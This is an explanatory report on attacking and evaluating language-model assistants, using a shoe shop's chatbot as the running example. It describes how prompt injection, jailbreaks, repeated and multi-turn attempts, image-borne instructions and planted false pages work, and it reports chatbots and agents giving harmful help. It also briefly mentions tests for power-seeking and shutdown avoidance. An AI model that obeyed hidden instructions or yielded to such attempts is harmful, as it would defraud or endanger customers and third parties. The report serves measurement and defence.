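The shoe shop wrote its 500 test questions with ordinary customers in mind. An attacker wants a particular failure, such as a refund for shoes nobody returned, and can keep changing the input until the assistant produces it.

Some attacks exploit weaknesses that customers also run into by accident, such as near-ties between two answers. Others depend on how a model receives its instructions.

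### One stream of text

A language model has no barrier between commands and data. When a shop uses one to answer customers, software joins the shop's rules, the customer's message and any emails or web pages into one sequence of tokens. By contrast, a well-written database program keeps commands and data apart, so if someone types a command into the surname field, the program stores it as a surname instead of running it.

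Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to rank the shop's rules above the customer's wishes and to treat documents as information rather than instructions. But the model learns this ranking from examples and only tends to follow it, so nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in an e-mail from having the same effect as a sentence in the system prompt.

If the shop told the assistant to ignore every instruction in an e-mail, the assistant couldn't do its job. The shop wants it to follow an instruction such as "Please cancel my order and refund my card" if the order belongs to the sender, but not to act on an e-mail that falsely claims a manager's authority. The difference is whether the sender has the right to make the request, and the text alone can't prove that.

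Jailbreaks exploit a similar difficulty. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *Malicious use of generative AI* that misuse is possible because models can't easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, and the model can only go by what they say about themselves.

### Gaps in safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of them with suitable replies. These examples are much less varied than the pretraining text, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training hardly covered. The request might be in an uncommon language, have an unusual layout, or come from a character in a story. Developers can add such forms to the training as they find them, but they can't list every way to word a request.

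Several small oddities can add up. In a simplified example, a model starts its reply to a harmful request with either a refusal or an answer, and the refusal's score is 4 points higher. Each unusual feature of the request cuts that lead by 2 points. At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives:

| Unusual features | Refusal's lead | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
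| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |

A tester who tried each feature alone would see refusals fall only to 88% and might conclude that no feature mattered much. In real models the effects combine less neatly, and a model that reasons before replying has more chances to detect the harm.

### When helpfulness and refusal conflict

Training also rewards a model for following instructions, keeping to a requested format and finishing the task. In ordinary use, these aims rarely conflict with the rule against harmful content. A crafted input can make them conflict by setting up a task in which refusing would break another instruction or leave apparently legitimate work unfinished. Whether the model refuses then depends on which aim training made stronger in that kind of situation.

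In *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied several models that were current at the start of the year. A common failure on requests with pictures was to give dangerous, usable details in the style of a neutral academic analysis.

Making refusal stronger everywhere would also turn away harmless requests, such as a customer's question about which solvent dissolves shoe glue.

### The search for a working input

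Attackers seldom succeed with their first input. They submit one, judge how close the output came to what they want, then revise the input and try again. The judgment can be a person's impression or a numerical score from a grader.

Feedback about which parts of an attack are right saves the attacker a great deal of work. If an attack needs the right choice for each of four features, and each has ten options, there are 10,000 combinations. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked may have to try them all, but one who can tell when each feature is right needs at most 40 attempts. A product that explains its refusals in detail therefore helps attackers as well as honest customers.

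A human tester can understand a reply and change approach completely, but tries relatively few inputs. GAO's investigators worked this way when they tested four popular chatbots in 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that they began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four chatbots, but follow-ups that the investigators improvised from each chatbot's answers worked. With only the prewritten prompts, they would have seen no failures.

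FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the group ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity.

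| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |

Some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

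A second language model can also run the search. It can read each reply and rewrite the request as a person would, thousands of times. But it may refuse to take part, and its success depends on the grader that scores its attempts. If the grader mistakes garbled text for harmful content, the search will produce more garbled text.

Attackers with their own copy of a model can also calculate which changes to the input make the reply they want more probable, rather than guess from the output. This requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but an input found on one model sometimes works on another.

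### Conversations and images

In a long conversation, the model bases each reply on everything written so far, including its own earlier replies. An attacker can start with harmless questions and move towards the goal in small steps. Each time the model complies, it becomes more likely to comply again, because it is continuing a text in which the assistant cooperates. The attacker can also collect answers that look harmless separately and combine them afterwards. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of these messages.

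An attacker can also put instructions in an image. The model converts the image into numbers that join the same sequence as the text, so it can treat words in a picture, such as a photograph of a damaged shoe, as an instruction. Safety training that consists mainly of written requests may not prepare a model for this.

In *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 had the best result on requests that combine text and images, responding safely 92.14% of the time. Models did well when a sentence and a picture were harmless separately but dangerous together. They did much worse on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, with safety scores as low as 44%, a weakness that an average over all image requests would hide.

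### When the model can act

An agent can carry out harmful instructions that a chatbot would leave to its user. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of how often agents do so. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news article, Arena picked 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models attempted each request five times in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models graded the results.

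The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with scam requests (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%), perhaps because a fraudulent message looks much like an ordinary business letter. The requests came from real users and nobody refined them against these models, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

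Models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with a written reply. The runs that began with a reply include the easy cases, because a model that recognises the danger immediately will naturally start by writing a refusal. The difference therefore doesn't show that making agents write first would make them safer.

In 29.5% of runs, the model used a tool before finally refusing. The tool call may have been harmless, such as listing some files, or it may have been part of the attack. A grader that read only the final reply would count all of these runs as safe.

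Tools matter even more for prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to use the product. If the shoe shop's assistant could only write text, hidden instructions in an e-mail might make it give a misleading answer. But it can also look up orders and issue refunds, so the same e-mail might lead it to pay a stranger or reveal another customer's address, and the person harmed may never have seen the e-mail.

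One web page planted with hidden instructions can also affect many people. If the assistant reads that page whenever someone asks about boot sizes, every customer who asks is exposed. The instructions stay in the assistant's context during later steps, when it may be working on something else.

The shop can limit the damage without relying on the model to recognise an attack. It can give the assistant access only to the current customer's orders and have a separate program check every refund. Neither measure prevents the assistant from giving that customer a false answer.

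### False documents

An attacker can make a model's answers worse without making it break any safety rule. Suppose the shoe shop lets its assistant search the web, and someone publishes a page that falsely gives the shop's return period as 60 days. Search software usually ranks pages by how well they match the question, so a page written around a common question may rank above the shop's own policy. The assistant then repeats the false figure in a well-written answer that cites a source.

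This differs from prompt injection because the page contains no instructions, so a filter for hidden commands finds nothing. A filter for dangerous content also misses the problem, because the output is a polite answer about returns. A grader that only compares the answer with the page marks the answer as well supported. Asking the question five times doesn't help either, because the assistant reads the same false page each time.

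An input can also make an answer worse without containing anything false. A customer might bury a simple complaint in pages of irrelevant detail, so that the assistant misses the order number or a slow agent takes many unnecessary steps. Customers also do this by accident, so the shop may not be able to tell whether the harm was intended.

The shop can measure its exposure by planting false pages in a private copy of the system. It should ask the same questions with and without them, counting each pairing of a question and a planted page as one trial. If 90% of the answers are good without the false pages and 70% are good with them, the pages have reduced the share of good answers by 20 percentage points. That figure applies to the pages the shop wrote, and a determined attacker might write more convincing ones.

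### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbot platforms in April, would help someone plan a violent attack. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about an explosive device and two to a scenario about the electrical grid. GAO described the tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released to the public in November.

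The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. According to Brinsa, they planned to end each test as soon as the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four chatbots produced such information in under 12 hours. In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques.

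GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It judged that a person could probably carry out the plans. Safety and time constraints kept the investigators from checking every step, and they built no device.

The test showed that a patient person without specialist AI skills could get this kind of help from all four products, but it did not measure how often they would succeed. The investigators ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Counting each attack campaign as one trial, each platform had one success in one trial, and the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 21% to 100%.

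Readers also can't use the results to rank the four companies, because GAO labelled the platforms A to D without disclosing which was which and didn't test any of them on both scenarios. It is unclear how much the chatbots contributed. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that advantage would require a comparison with people who had only a search engine.

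Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and told GAO that three of them, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. This figure is very different from GAO's, but the two are compatible because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted campaigns. The campaign is the better unit for this kind of risk because an attacker can put up with hundreds of refusals and harmless replies if the conversation as a whole produces a usable plan.

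### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

GAO's test had no harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have passed. The testing company Artificial Analysis addresses this problem in its Safety Index, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests under common attack techniques. Its score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on similar subjects it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

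For example, one model might refuse 99% of harmful requests but answer only 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. If refusals counted double, the first would score 86 and the second 95. A ranking by refusals alone would put the first model ahead.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add malicious tool use later.

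The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker faces, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. The scores are a less reliable guide for a business that runs an open-weight model behind its own filters, because its product may be safer than the model tested alone.

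Artificial Analysis, GAO, FAR.AI and Arena all tested whether a model helps users who make harmful requests. Prompt injection is a greater risk for the shoe shop, because few of its customers will ask about weapons but anyone can send it an e-mail containing hidden instructions. A model that reliably refuses to describe a bomb may still follow a hidden instruction to issue a refund, because nothing in that instruction is dangerous in itself.

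### What developers have changed

According to ABC News, the four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. GAO ran its test before those improvements, so the results can't show whether the changes work. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's audits of IT and cybersecurity, still considers the technology dangerous in its current state and thinks the risk of misuse is growing.

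An earlier GAO overview lists protections that NIST has identified: using human feedback to strengthen refusals, filtering what users type, and using a separate model to look for attacks. FAR.AI also describes filters on outputs and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 would get through. The real share is probably higher, because attackers look for inputs that defeat every layer at once.

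Layered safeguards can nevertheless make a large difference. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. It credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, and says a known defence exists for every weakness it found. The comparison is between companies at one time, so it is better evidence that good safeguards work than that any company's safeguards have improved.

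GAO and FAR.AI had different goals and may have tested different model versions, which may explain why Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's tests in the spring while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's in July. GAO's investigators needed one plan from each chatbot and could adapt to its replies, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a reusable attack that would work on most requests in a domain.

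A single attack on one of the newest models usually fails, but attackers can try more than once. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, puts the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026.

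## Why repeated attempts make rare failures likely

A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone sends the same request again, because its outputs vary from run to run. An attacker who can make enough attempts may therefore easily produce a failure so rare that a company's tests miss it.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In all other cases at least one attempt succeeds, so

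$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This is pass@k, except that "success" now means the attack worked.

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 1,000 attempts when p is 0.1%. If each attempt costs one cent, the attacker spends about $10 on average.

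The same failure rate would hurt the shoe shop even if nobody attacked it. Its assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, so about 100 customers a day would get a bad answer. Those failures would be spread across many subjects, whereas an attacker can aim every attempt at the same refund.

The shop could block an account after ten suspicious requests, which would cut the attacker's chance of success to 1% per account. But someone who opens 100 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts. With prompt injection, the attacker may not have to repeat anything, because every customer whose question leads the assistant to a planted web page adds an attempt.

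### What has to vary between attempts

Repetition helps only if something changes from one attempt to the next. If a server gave exactly the same answer every time, 1,000 identical requests would amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes such variation a condition for any success rate based on many attempts, and recommends checking how many responses were different.

Even with the randomness removed, an attacker can keep trying by changing the wording. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests to then-current models and checked by hand every output their grader flagged. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With up to 100 altered versions of each request, the figure was 41%, and with up to 10,000 it was 78%.

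At temperature zero, resending the plain requests up to 500 times rarely worked. The altered versions still worked, with success rates between 1 and 28 percentage points lower than at temperature 1, depending on the model. Few of the successful prompts were reliable. When Hughes and colleagues resent them at temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful text only about 30% of the time. The attack worked mainly by trying many different versions of each request.

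### Rates from the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Models have become harder to attack since 2024, but they still sometimes fail. Gray Swan publishes current failure rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The table lists the tracker's failure rates for a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons, next to the rates the formula gives for 50 independent attempts.

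| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

The figures for 50 attempts are calculations that assume every attempt has the same chance of success. Results from Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that the chance varies. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had that chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average participant sent over 1,200, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Some of the others may have given up early, but differences in skill and choice of target probably matter too.

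### Why the average grows more slowly than the formula predicts

The requests in a test also differ. An average rate of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of working, or that a few requests work often and the rest never do.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% for every request | 1.4% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 2.8% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 1.4% | 38% | 50% |
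| 14% for a tenth of the requests, zero for the rest | 1.4% | 10% | 10% |

The first attempts break the easy requests, and further attempts on those requests don't raise the total. So if success rates differ between requests, using the average rate in the formula always overstates the share of requests an attacker can break.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100, so the success rate rose more slowly here too.

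An attack's success also depends on what the model is doing. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent that operated software through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so an average over both settings would not accurately describe either one.

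Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a way of predicting what many attempts would achieve. They assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts $N$, they show that

$$\text{share of requests not yet broken} \approx C \cdot N^{-\alpha}$$

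where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model, the attack and the grader. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts, so each halving costs more than the last. If every request had a 1.4% chance, each halving would take the same 49 attempts.

The test covered two models, three attacks, two graders and 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The ordinary formula, applied to each request separately, was off by 12 points and usually too low. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A tester who then records its success rate as zero will predict that it never works, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least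 once in 1,000 attempts. The formula can err in either direction, depending on whether the tester uses one average rate or a separate estimate for each request.

More attempts can also change which attack looks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the attack model.

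Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law, and adds that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty is known to produce curves that resemble one. A company can still use such a curve to predict results slightly beyond the range it tested, but predictions far outside that range are risky.

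### Attackers who learn from failures

The formula can also understate the danger, because it assumes that attempt 500 is no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who reads the refusals and adjusts will improve. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 failures, the attacker has a 96% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts, compared with 39% if it stayed at 0.1%.

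Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a whole conversation on 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the increase comes from extra chances, because a conversation contains several messages. If each message had an independent 2.74% chance of success, about ten messages would give a 24.68% chance of at least one success. But for Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was 35 percentage points lower in conversations.

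Experts with time to study one model do better still. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that discusses tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies says a dedicated team had broken every leading model it tested, although this had become much harder. A low success rate for prewritten attacks is therefore weak evidence of how long a model would withstand such a team.

Repeated attempts don't always succeed, though. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 e-mails to an assistant running Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded. If each e-mail had had a 0.1% chance of success, we would expect about six to have worked. But many of the e-mails may have used similar tricks, which would make them equivalent to far fewer than 6,000 independent attempts.

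Newer models also resist repeated attempts better. On one Gray Swan test of prompt injection, The Decoder reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If every attempt had the same chance, 2.0% would mean about 0.13% per attempt, and there would still be a 74% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded. If a few attacks account for most of the successes, further attempts would raise the chance of success much less.

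### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If the shop's assistant fails on 0.1% of questions, a test of 500 questions will probably produce no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst questions will be in a much larger set.

A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad output. They can sample many answers or calculate the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities. A model that refused two queries when each was tried once may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output for one and a one-in-a-thousand chance for the other.

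They then look only at the riskiest queries. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the theory suggests, under fairly general conditions, that

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx c + d\,\ln n$$

for large $n$. Jones and colleagues plot the ten riskiest test queries on this scale, fit a straight line and extend it. The table shows an invented example based on a test of 1,000 queries.

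| Number of queries | Chance of a bad output from the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (10⁻³) | test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (10⁻²·²⁵) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (10⁻¹·⁶⁹) | forecast |

If the failure rate of the worst query is written as 10^-x, x shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In a test of 1,000 queries, none produces a bad output more than once in 1,000 tries, but a product that handles 100,000 queries should expect one that does so about once in 50 tries.

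To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the true values. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off.

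A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. An underestimate may lead a company to release an unsafe product.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and predicted whether the riskiest query would produce harmful instructions more than half the time. Their predictions were correct in 75% of cases. This method is more realistic, but it requires at least 100 answers per query.

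The method also worked on ordinary instructions. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory in a similar way to queries that nobody has tried yet. If a share $q$ of queries has a risk above some limit, the chance that $n$ queries include at least one of them is $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula as for repeated attempts. If one question in 10,000 is that risky, the shop will almost certainly receive at least one every day.

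These forecasts require the test queries to come from the same source as the later ones. The shop could meet this condition fairly well by using a random sample of last month's questions. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate this condition, and Jones and colleagues did not test their method against one. The line is also based on only ten queries, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

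### When attack success rates can be compared

People who buy or build models often compare attack success rates directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for doing so. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Violating the first condition, they write, is like judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

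A 2023 paper on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival one. The first figure came from choosing the most harmful of 392 responses to each request, while the second came from a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the new attack was better.

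Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Anyone who claims that an attack is effective should show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

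The second condition can fail because of the requests or the grader. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which breaks no sensible rule. Graders can also make different mistakes on different models. In one hypothetical example, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but it measures failure rates of 46% and 60%. This happens if it misses more harmful outputs from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

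Attack success rates also depend on small details of the set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model and got success rates between 71% and 85%, depending on choices such as the prompt format and the model's numerical precision. Without a system message, the rate was 47%.

Current figures don't show whether Opus 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra is safer. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is higher than the 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it covers 15 attempts instead of one and concerns prompt injection instead of chemical weapons.

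### One model, very different success rates

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They used an ordinary temperature of 0.8 and varied only the number of answers they collected and the grader.

| Answers per request | What counted as a success | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
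| 1 | Any of the three automatic methods below | 0% |
| 100 | At least one answer without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| 100 | A trained classifier judged the selected answer harmful | 80% |
| 100 | A language model with a detailed rubric judged at least one answer harmful | 50% |
| 100 | A person judged at least one answer harmful, by informal reading | about 42% |

The phrase list gave 100% partly because it counted incoherent text as a success. The informal reading agreed well with the rubric, but its 42% is only a rough figure because it had no written criteria. Even at 42%, the model gave harmful help with about 21 requests it had refused in the single-answer test.

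Counting answers instead of requests would change the result again. With 100 answers to each of 50 requests, there are 5,000 answers. If each of the 21 requests produced just one harmful answer, the failure rate per answer would be 0.42%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. The rate under this rule falls as the number of attempts grows, and in this example it would very probably be zero.

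A company worried about persistent attackers needs to know the share of requests that fail at least once over repeated attempts, while one that wants to know how many harmful answers its customers will see needs the share of all answers that are harmful. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts, alongside results from repeating the unaltered requests equally often. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what a successful attack costs, which is easier for a business to use. If a fraudulent refund is worth $80 and the attempts needed to get it cost $10, the attack is profitable even though 999 out of 1,000 attempts fail.

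## What a red-team exercise that finds nothing shows

The shoe shop's red team tried to break the assistant and observed no failures. The assistant may be hard to break, or the team may have made too few attempts or the wrong ones. How much a null result shows depends partly on the number of independent trials and how rare the failure is, and the shop can calculate the effect of both.

### The rule of three

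If an assistant fails on a share $p$ of prompts, $n$ independent prompts will all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, the same expression as for an attacker who fails $n$ times in a row. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were above the bound, a null result would happen less than one time in 20. The shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

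Suppose the red team used 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and found no failures. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.574%, and the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives 0.577%. If the shop's 100,000 daily questions resembled the test prompts, the assistant could give as many as 574 bad answers a day.

| Prompts, all passed | 95% upper bound | Bad answers a day at that rate |
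|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 574 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 143 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

To bring the bound down to one bad answer a day, the shop would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) reminds surgeons to apply it when colleagues report no complications, and when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon whose first 50 patients all survived an operation can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

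### How far a null result should shift belief

An upper bound doesn't tell the shop whether to launch. Kaur approaches that decision by comparing two possible failure rates, one that is too high ($p_u$) and one that is acceptable ($p_s$), usually half as high. Either could produce a null result, but the lower rate does so more often. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

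To update its belief, the shop multiplies the odds that the rate is too high by $\Lambda_0$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Suppose the shop thinks that failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 are equally likely. After 520 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. An assistant that fails 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one that fails 1 in 2,000 would pass them all 77% of the time, so passing hardly distinguishes the two.

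To reduce the odds to a chosen fraction $\tau$ of what they were, the shop needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is $p_s/p_u$, here one half. Kaur calculates these sample sizes:

| Effect of a null result on the odds that the rate is too high | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
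| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A red-team exercise of ordinary size that finds nothing is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur looked at eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Finding no failures with any one of these suites would at least halve the odds that a model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, but none is large enough to do the same for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

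Which row the shop needs depends on how bad a mistake would be and on what the shop believed beforehand. Suppose launching an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The shop should then launch only when the odds that the assistant is unsafe are below 1 to 100. If it starts from even odds, it needs the bottom row. If it already put the chance that the assistant was unsafe at only 10%, cutting the odds to about an eleventh of their starting value would be enough.

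Showing that a new version of a model is safer than the old one can take thousands of prompts. According to Kaur, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Rates too low for any benchmark

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. By the same formula, finding no failures in that many prompts halves the odds only if the failure rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 (1 in 72,000) or higher. For rarer harms, no feasible benchmark can meet even this weak standard by finding nothing, and Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

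This limit applies to one grading rule at a time. A grader that also counted borderline answers as failures would record a higher failure rate, which might be high enough to test. But the result would describe borderline answers as well as the serious harm the developer was worried about.

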